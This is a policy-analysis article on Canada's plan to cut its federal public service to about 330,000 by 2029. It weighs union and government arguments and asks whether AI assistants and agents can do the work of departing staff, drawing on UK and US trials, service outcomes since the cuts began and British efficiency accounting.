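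PSAC also says departments where most employees are women face the largest numbers of notices, and names four. The official data only partly support this. Health Canada sent letters to about 21 per cent of its employees and Global Affairs Canada to 43 per cent, well above the average of 11 per cent. But the share was only 7 per cent at Employment and Social Development Canada and 4 per cent at the immigration department.

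The Treasury Board Secretariat declined to comment on the union's data or method. Mohammad Kamal, a spokesperson for Treasury Board president Shafqat Ali, said only some people who get letters are eventually laid off, and that suggesting otherwise was misleading. He added that departments must still meet their legal duties on employment equity. This doesn't address the union's main point, because women could be overrepresented both among those who get letters and among those who leave. PSAC has asked the government to publish a breakdown by group, which would settle the question.

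### The case for a smaller public service

Ministers justify the cuts mainly by pointing to the growth of the public service. In the 2025 budget speech, Champagne said the public service had grown faster than the population since 2019 (quoted in the Lethbridge Herald, 2025). His claim is correct. The workforce grew by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while the population grew by just under 10 per cent, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Population of the Federal Public Service*.

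The deficit adds to the pressure to cut. *Budget shows what Carney's big promises will cost* (Reevely, 2025) reports that the government expected a deficit of $78.3 billion in 2025-26, falling to $56.6 billion by 2029-30. Without the review, the 2029-30 deficit would be about $69 billion. Reevely calls the planned cuts the deepest in 30 years, slightly larger than Stephen Harper's 4.5 per cent but a third as deep as the 14.9 per cent cut by Jean Chrétien's government in 1995.

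Some critics want the government to go further. In *Ottawa's Footprint Keeps Growing Despite Cutbacks* (July 2026), Lau welcomed the latest fall in staff numbers but objected that the workforce was still 34.3 per cent larger than in 2015, while the population had grown by 16.5 per cent. The Canadian Taxpayers Federation estimates that the government would save about $7 billion in 2026 if its workforce had grown no faster than the population over the past decade.

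By that standard, the right size today would be about 300,000. But starting from 2015 favours this argument, because the Harper government had just cut about 26,000 jobs. If the workforce had grown with the population since 2010, it would now have about 346,000 people, almost exactly the number in March 2026. Population growth can justify reversing the hiring of the early 2020s, but it can't show that 330,000 is the right number, because that depends on what the government wants its staff to do.

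### The case against

The unions say the government is cutting people whose work the public needs. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada gives scientists, engineers and food inspectors as examples. "Every single one of those jobs reflect public services being delivered," PSAC president Sharon DeSousa said when the target was announced. After Budget 2026, PSAC complained that the government was making promises while cutting the workers who would have to keep them.

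DeSousa's statement is too sweeping, since some jobs support programmes that the government has ended, such as the carbon rebate. But the more specific warnings deserve attention. *Warnings from the front lines of federal cuts* (Macdonald, 2026) collects 282 cuts from frontline workers' accounts and groups them under themes such as waiting times, safety and weaker law enforcement. These workers have an interest in keeping their jobs, but they know better than most people what their offices have stopped doing.

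Another objection is that the government is cutting the wrong costs. The Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE), a union for economists, policy analysts and translators, notes that the promised 20 per cent reduction in consulting applies only to about $5 billion of management consulting. CAPE's *Massive public service cuts make Carney’s 'strong economy’ unattainable for most Canadians* puts total spending on outside contractors at $23.1 billion, so the reduction would save about $1 billion, or 4 per cent of the total. Cutting headcount may not reduce costs if departments replace employees with contractors.

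CAPE also says remote work could save $40 billion over ten years, while the government is bringing staff back to the office four days a week. CAPE's members would benefit from remote work, so the estimate needs independent checking, but even a quarter of that would be $1 billion a year.

The cuts are also a political problem for the Liberals, who campaigned in 2025 on capping the public service instead of cutting it. In a survey that year for PSAC, a public service union, 51 per cent of respondents opposed tens of thousands of layoffs and 36 per cent supported widespread layoffs. Asking about layoffs probably helped the union, because most of the reduction so far has come from expired contracts and voluntary departures.

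Members of Parliament have had trouble judging either side's case. In late 2025, Conservative MP Pat Kelly accused Ali of withholding details from the parliamentary budget officer (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #18 for Government Operations and Estimates*). Ali replied that the plans weren't final and that it would be unfair to tell the budget officer before the employees, which was a reasonable argument for a short delay.

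All 83 organisations had replied to the budget officer by January 2026, but many left out the effects on staff or services. Nearly all those that did assess the effect on services expected little or none, according to the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *PBO information requests regarding Planned Reductions under the 2025 Comprehensive Expenditure Review* (2026). Most of the 83 asked for their answers to remain confidential, so the public can't check how departments reached that conclusion.

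## Can AI do the work of the people who leave?

AI can do some of the departing employees' work, especially drafting, translating, searching and sorting files. It is much less certain that AI can cover a tenth of the public service's work by 2029. The departments' published savings plans often mention AI but don't match tools to jobs, and most of the planned staff reduction came before the government announced its technology fund.

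### Has the government said that AI will replace staff?

The annex to Budget 2025 describes how each organisation will meet its savings target. About a dozen plans include AI, counting the regional development agencies as one, and at least six more include automation. Most of the wording is brief. Natural Resources Canada will adopt "new approaches to leverage AI", and Public Services and Procurement Canada will use chatbots and self-service tools. Employment and Social Development Canada will use more AI to automate internal processes, but the same sentence also lists cuts to office space, consultants and travel. None of the plans gives a figure for the jobs that a tool will replace.

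The Canada Revenue Agency has the most specific plan. It expects automation to halve the repetitive tasks in part of its risk scoring, which helps it decide which taxpayers to examine. The labour saved depends on how much of a team's time those tasks take now. Halving them would free 20 per cent of the team's time if they take up 40 per cent of it, but only 5 per cent if they take up 10 per cent.

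The agency also expects to save $235 million in 2028-29 and reinvest $149 million of that in better service, stronger enforcement and the collection of tax debts, with staff moving to cases that need human judgment. Fisheries and Oceans Canada wants digital tools to give its officers more time on the water, and the Department of Justice wants AI to help it meet growing demand for legal advice. These are sensible uses of AI, but helping existing staff do more doesn't by itself let a department manage with fewer people.

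The annex's largest category, "modernising government operations", includes large savings that involve no software. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police and Veterans Affairs Canada account for 37 per cent of the category's savings in 2028-29. Nearly all of that comes from paying less for medical cannabis and changing how police disability pensions rise with inflation.

The Department of Finance's *Briefing binder created for the Deputy Minister of Finance* (2026) reports that the department will cut 94 full-time equivalents by 2028-29. It lists automation and AI alongside merging policy teams, centralising administration and spending less on travel. By April 2026, the first month of the review's first year, the department had already made about 60 per cent of the reductions by managing vacancies and limiting outside hiring.

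The Finance Department's staffing forecast doesn't seem to be built around automation either. Between 2026-27 and 2028-29, the department expects to lose 12 per cent of its internal services staff, who do work such as human resources and accounting, and 11 per cent of its economic and fiscal policy staff. If AI were driving the cuts, the department would probably be cutting routine administrative jobs much faster than policy jobs.

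The same briefing has the closest match between new technology and job cuts, at the Office of the Chief Actuary, which values public pension plans. The office will use new valuation systems, automation and self-service tools, including a pension calculator for judges, and will reduce its staff by 0.6 of a full-time equivalent.

Senior officials, including Michael Sabia, the head of the public service, have mostly explained the cuts as the result of shrinking or ending programmes. The Department of Finance describes the review as an attempt to improve productivity, but it told departments to look for activities that were underperforming, duplicated or outside the federal government's main role. Departments can justify ending an activity on those grounds whether or not AI could do it.

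Ministers have therefore been fairly cautious, claiming that technology will help a smaller workforce remain productive. The unions reject the idea that services can stay the same. PSAC's *Protect Canada’s public services* predicts "more pressure on workers, and weaker services for everyone". Neither side has published an estimate of how much work AI would have to take over.

### How much time would AI have to save?

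Suppose ten people each work 7.5 hours (450 minutes) a day, or 4,500 minutes in total. If one leaves and the workload stays the same, the other nine each have 500 minutes of work to do in a 450-minute day, so each must save 50 minutes.

About 45 of those minutes come from doing their own work faster and the other 5 from doing the same with their share of the departed colleague's work. Trials usually measure the time people save on their existing work, so 45 minutes, or 10 per cent, is the fairer comparison.

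The figure changes quickly with the workload:

| Change in workload after 10 per cent of staff leave | Minutes each remaining person must save per day |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent less work | 0 |
| 4 per cent less work | 30 |
| No change | 50 |
| 3 per cent more work | 65 |

Some federal work is disappearing. The tax agency no longer needs staff to run the consumer carbon rebate, the federal fuel charge or the digital services tax. Natural Resources Canada is ending its tree-planting programme and its home renovation grants. AI doesn't need to replace people who worked on programmes like these, but not everyone who left worked on one.

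Cutting a programme's budget doesn't always cut its workload. If a department halves a $20 million grant programme and the same number of people apply, officers still have to read every application and will have more refusals to explain. Demand can also rise for reasons a department doesn't control. An ageing population brings more pension applications, and a bad fire season brings more requests for emergency maps.

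The time each remaining employee would need to save also depends on the starting date. Falling from the 2024 peak to 330,000 people would require each of them to save about 52 minutes a day if the workload stayed the same. Measured from March 2026, the figure is 21 minutes, because most of the reduction had already happened. The lower figure is right only if the remaining staff had fully taken on the work of those who had already left. Where a backlog had built up, they would need to save more than 21 minutes to clear it.

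Average time savings also don't show whether AI can do the work of the particular people who leave. If a fishing boat inspector leaves, an economist who saves an hour with an AI assistant can't use that hour to do the inspections. The early retirement incentive makes this harder to manage, because employees decide whether to apply based on their age and pension, not on how easily software could do their work. The Department of Finance notes that a department's head must consider whether services will continue before approving an application. That safeguard can prevent the worst losses, but it doesn't provide a tool to do the work of employees whose applications are approved.

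### What have trials of AI assistants found?

The best-known government trials took place in Britain and the United States. Britain's Government Digital Service gave about 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot in the last three months of 2024. The Department for Business and Trade separately evaluated 1,000 Copilot licences over the same period. The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to about 3,500 people from October 2024 to March 2025 and compared users with colleagues who didn't have it. Pennsylvania began a ChatGPT pilot in January 2024 with 175 state employees from 14 agencies.

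| Trial | How researchers judged the time | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Users' own estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diaries, interviews and observed tasks | Faster writing, but no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Survey answers from users and non-users | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Pennsylvania | Users' own estimates | 95 minutes saved on days when they used ChatGPT |

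The time savings reported in Pennsylvania are about twice what Canada needs, but they cover only the days when people used the tool. Someone who used it two days a week and saved no time on the other days would average 38 minutes a day. The pilot was also small, and its participants may have had work better suited to the tool than most state employees do.

The British savings of 19 and 26 minutes are less than the 45 minutes needed to absorb a full 10 per cent cut, but close to the roughly 20 minutes a day that staff would need to save on their existing work to absorb the cuts still to come. In theory, then, giving every federal employee an AI assistant could almost make up for the remaining cuts.

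That conclusion depends on everyone saving the average amount, but border officers and prison guards won't. If 60 per cent of the public service did enough desk work to save 26 minutes a day and the rest saved nothing, the average would fall to about 16 minutes. If only half of that time went into useful extra work, the gain would be about 8 minutes.

People also misjudge how much time they save. In early 2025, the research group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Civil servants may not make the same mistake about emails, which are much simpler than changes to a large program, but the result does make a survey a weak basis for deciding how many people a department can do without.

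The Department for Work and Pensions partly fixed this by asking people without Copilot how long the same kinds of task took them. Its result of 19 minutes may be more accurate than the larger trial's 26, but both rely on what people remember.

A large experiment in private companies used better measurements. Researchers randomly chose which of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms would get an AI assistant, then tracked their activity through software records. Workers who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, or 24 minutes a day, but the researchers found no change in the amount or kind of other work they did.

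Staff at the Department for Business and Trade wrote summaries faster and to a higher standard with Copilot, but they were slower and less accurate when they used it to analyse data in Excel. They made presentation slides faster, though the slides were worse. Most of the licences went to volunteers, who were probably keener than average, but the evaluators still couldn't find firm evidence that the saved time had made the department more productive.

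Saved time might not become output. It often comes in small pieces, such as three minutes on an email and six on meeting notes, and people may use it to check another document more carefully or to finish work on time instead of in the evening. These are real benefits, but a manager who wants to cut one job from a team of ten needs the other nine people to use their saved time to do that person's work. This is fairly easy when everyone handles the same kind of claim from one queue, but it may be impossible in a team of specialists.

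Canada's own pilots don't show whether AI can do the work of departing staff. Published results for the federal tools CANChat, GCtranslate and AI Answers cover numbers of users or words, satisfaction or accuracy, but not working time saved. As CANChat spreads, Shared Services Canada could measure time saved by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams first, then comparing the number of files they finish and mistakes they make with those of teams still waiting for it.

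### Are newer tools good enough?

All four government trials used tools from 2024 or early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Scores on GDPval, an OpenAI test made up of work from 44 occupations, including compliance officers and administrative managers in government, show this improvement. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, a newer model, GPT-5.4, did so in 83 per cent.

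That result doesn't mean software can do 83 per cent of a department's jobs, because each task in the test comes with clear instructions and the necessary files. A policy analyst may spend most of a morning finding the latest version of a file and working out what the minister wants, then write the briefing note in an hour. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the quality of AI's writing or analysis is the main obstacle.

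In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, programmers from its first experiment took about 18 per cent less time when they used newer AI tools, although the plausible range ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The true gain was probably larger, because many participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Within about a year, the likely effect had changed from a loss of time to a gain well above the 10 per cent that Canada needs. But both experiments covered only programmers, who are a small part of the public service.

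An AI assistant speeds up small parts of almost everyone's day, while newer tools called agents could take over most of a single process. Suppose an officer spends an hour on each application, including 40 minutes gathering and comparing documents. If an agent could reliably do 30 minutes of that work, the officer could handle twice as many applications and still make every decision.

If 4,000 people did that kind of work, the department could handle the same number of applications with 2,000. The government would need seven or eight changes of that size to cover the rest of its planned reduction. Some of its work is suitable, since taxes, benefits and immigration all involve large numbers of similar files. But mistakes in these services can do the most harm, and AI agents would need access to old systems that often can't exchange information.

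The gains from agents would therefore be spread much less evenly than the gains from assistants. A few large offices might need far fewer people, while most inspectors, scientists and guards would notice little difference. A 10 per cent target for the whole public service does not show where those gains will be, so departments could easily cut too little in some places and too much in others.

### Will the tools arrive before the staff leave?

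For the most part, the staff are leaving first, and the fund's money will continue for two years after the deadline for the reduction.

| Date | Workforce | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 60 per cent of the planned fall is complete | The main AI tools are still in pilots or limited use |
| April 2026 | The savings review begins to reduce budgets | GCtranslate begins its wider roll-out |
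| October 2026 | Departments have identified 18,809 positions to eliminate | CANChat is spreading in stages |
| November 2026 | The government says the reduction is on track | The government announces the fund |
| January 2027 | The last early retirements take effect | The fund is in its first year |
| March 2029 | Target date for a workforce of about 330,000 | Two years of funding remain |
| March 2031 | | The fund ends |

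Even a project that goes well may finish too late to help. If the fund approves a new claims system in the middle of 2027 and the department needs 18 months to build and test it, the system would be ready around the beginning of 2029. Staff would then have about three months to learn it before the deadline. Large federal projects have usually taken much longer than 18 months.

Departments can start using AI assistants sooner, and a capable programmer with an AI coding tool can build in days a small program that would once have taken months. This is the best argument against worrying too much about the fund's timetable, although these tools don't replace the systems that pay benefits or collect taxes.

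The order matters because, as Phoenix showed, a department needs its experienced employees most when a new system fails. The department could reduce the risk by keeping a team until the new system has handled a full year's work without a growing backlog, and then cutting the posts. That would delay some of the savings but cost much less than rebuilding a service after it fails.

### What has happened to services so far?

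Five federal organisations, including the food inspection agency and the prison service, told the Parliamentary Budget Officer that they expected their cuts to have a "low" or "limited" effect on services. They were responding to the officer's first request, and planned to save $1.5 billion over four years and remove 1,927 full-time equivalents.

The budget officer accused the government of "disregarding its legislative obligations" by withholding those answers, and got them only after a Commons committee demanded them.

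The wider request went to all 83 organisations, and those that provided staffing figures reported a total of 13,169 fewer full-time equivalents by 2029-30. The true total will be higher, since the organisations that withheld their figures account for more than a tenth of the savings. According to the Parliamentary Budget Officer, only a few organisations gave concrete examples of how their programmes might change. Unless they also explain what the departing employees were doing, it is hard to believe that losing so many will have almost no effect.

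The clearest warning comes from tax call centres, where the number of agents fell from 7,800 to 3,500, according to *Cuts Have Consequences*, the union PIPSC's summary of the auditor general's October 2025 report. The Canada Revenue Agency answered only 5 per cent of June calls within its standard time, and complaints rose by 145 per cent. The main filing deadline is at the end of April, so the usual spring rush doesn't explain the June result.

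The tax agency had hired many temporary staff during the pandemic, and some of those jobs would have ended anyway. But it cut the number of agents by more than half before it replaced its weak chatbot with a much better one in November 2025, and callers had to wait in the meantime.

Immigration is harder to judge. The Canada Employment and Immigration Union's *Canada's immigration system is being decimated by budget cuts* summarises an earlier Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives report for the union's members. The immigration department had eliminated 17 per cent of its staff, and by December 2025 no major type of application had its backlog under control. The department was already using AI to sort routine applications, but this wasn't enough to prevent the delays. The government also limits how many permanent residents it admits each year. When more people qualify than it plans to admit,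 some have to wait no matter how many officers or computers the department has.

The Canadian Press (2026) reports that the Bureau of Pensions Advocates, whose lawyers help veterans challenge decisions about disability benefits, was eliminating almost 100 temporary positions, including 24 lawyers. That was a reduction of 44 per cent. A spokesperson for Veterans Affairs Canada said the bureau had received temporary money to deal with a backlog and was returning to its normal size. The president of the lawyers' association replied that demand was rising and waits would grow.

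Both could be right about the bureau, since a backlog can shrink while new cases increase. AI could help the remaining lawyers read medical files and prepare arguments, which might let each take more cases. But the department gave the end of temporary funding, not AI, as the reason for the cut. The number of waiting veterans a year after the cut would show whether normal staffing was enough.

Some possible harms won't appear in waiting times. In August, scientists and other professionals rallied in Ottawa against cuts at three departments while more than 700 wildfires burned across the country. *Public service cuts putting Canadians at risk from climate disasters* (Morrison, 2026) reports their union's argument that the affected employees forecast floods, monitor smoke and turn satellite data into emergency maps. The union did not show that the cuts had caused a missed warning. However, a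 smaller forecasting team might manage in an ordinary year and fail only when several disasters happen at once, so the lack of a failure so far is weak evidence that the cuts are safe.

Macdonald's November 2026 study for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, which covers 282 cuts, is the broadest collection of warnings. Its first theme is an "explosion of wait times". Other themes include services for Indigenous people and "own goals", which are cuts that defeat their own purpose.

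Frontline workers' accounts can reveal problems that national averages hide, but they can't show how common those problems are, because workers with a complaint are more likely to come forward than workers whose offices are coping. They also can't separate delays caused by the cuts from earlier ones. The 282 cases are most useful as a list of services to check, and the departments could respond to many of them by publishing waiting times from before and after each cut.

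The government generally responds to such warnings by saying it designed the review to protect essential services. The Department of Finance says central officials worked with departments to make sure their proposals wouldn't harm Canadians' health, safety or national security, and that a cabinet committee examined every proposal. This describes how ministers made the decisions in 2025, before the cuts began, so it doesn't address a worker's account of what happened afterwards.

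Waits depend on how many people apply and how well an office works, as well as on its staff, so the evidence also doesn't support CAPE's argument that cutting the public service simply means "making Canadians wait longer". For example, new Old Age Security applicants waited longer after the pension moved to a modern computer system, but the department was also losing staff that year, and the published figures don't separate the two causes.

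### How could Canada tell an efficiency from a cut in service?

HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, distinguishes efficiencies from savings in its *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026). An efficiency means producing the same or more for less money, or producing more for the same money. A saving is a reduction in planned spending for any other reason, such as a change of policy or a fall in demand. Deliberately lowering the quality of a service to cut its cost does not count as an efficiency.

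Several of Canada's plans become easier to understand with these definitions:

| Planned change | What it would be in British terms |
|---|---|
| Shared Services Canada cancels software licences that nobody uses | An efficiency |
| Natural Resources Canada ends its tree-planting programme | A saving |
| Statistics Canada replaces some surveys with statistical models | An efficiency if the results are as good, otherwise a saving |
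| Fisheries and Oceans Canada lets builders of small, low-risk projects check their own compliance | An efficiency if fish are equally well protected, though builders take on some of the work |

A government can reasonably decide that a programme is no longer worth its cost, but it should then defend the loss of the programme instead of presenting the saving as a gain from better technology. Public Safety Canada, for example, plans to automate tasks with AI and to close its library and a centre that works on resilience. A lower total cost would not by itself show which change had produced the saving.

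A department can tell them apart only if it records what it was doing before the change. Suppose a benefits office has 100 employees who process 200,000 claims a year and make mistakes in 4 per cent of them. The office introduces an AI tool, and ten employees leave.

| Result after one year | Claims processed | Claims with mistakes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 4% | An efficiency, with each person processing 11 per cent more |
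| B | 180,000 | 4% | Less output, with each person processing the same number as before |
| C | 200,000 | 8% | The same volume but a worse service |

All three offices would report the same fall in staff and saving on salaries. Only the other two columns show whether the tool did the work of the people who left. In result B, the tool had no measurable effect, and 20,000 people are still waiting.

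If the ten employees cost $1.3 million a year and the software costs $300,000, the gain in result A is $1 million. HM Treasury subtracts such expenses before reporting efficiencies. The office would also have to count overtime and contractors. The Department of Finance doesn't expect its spending on contractors to rise because of the review. Other departments could commit to the same and publish their contractor spending each year.

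British experience also suggests how much to expect from technology. Departments there reported £9.2 billion of efficiencies and £7.2 billion of savings in 2025-26. Technology and digital transformation accounted for £366 million, or 4 per cent of the efficiencies. Redesigning policies and services accounted for seven times as much, but that category includes some digital work, so technology probably contributed more than 4 per cent. The department that runs Britain's benefits system saved about £24 million by improving its online services so that fewer people needed to call.

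These figures come from the departments themselves, and Britain's public auditor has not checked them. *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (2026), from the British think tank the Institute for Government, calls for more detail about where the totals came from. So a good definition is not enough if outsiders can't see the numbers behind it.

The British target is also more modest than Canada's. Under the UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans*, every department should become at least 1 per cent more efficient each year. Canada's workforce is due to shrink by an average of about 2.1 per cent a year between 2024 and 2029. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the British one measures spending and the Canadian one measures people. But if Canadian departments improved at the British minimum rate, efficiency would cover roughly half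 of the reduction, and the rest would have to come from doing less.

Canada doesn't yet have a comparable system for judging the review. The Parliamentary Budget Officer said in January that it was unclear whether the government would publish the effects on staff and services, or how it would report on results. The office had found the same lack of detail in the cuts that followed the 2012 budget. In April the new budget officer, Annette Ryan, told a Commons committee that the spring economic update had few specific objectives, according to meadowlakeNOW's *New PBO says economic update lacks details on targets, results* (2026).

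Ryan's office has taken no position on whether AI can replace the staff who leave. It has asked for the data needed to find out, starting from before the cuts: each large service's number of completed cases, waiting time, error rate, and full cost of employees, contractors and software.

A department would also need a comparison to credit AI with an improvement. It could introduce a tool in half of its regional offices and wait six months before giving it to the others. If waits fell only in the offices with the tool, AI would be the likely reason, whereas a drop in applications might explain a fall everywhere. Such a trial costs little, but departments need to start it soon, while some offices are still unchanged, because eventually every office will have the same software and a tenth fewer people.
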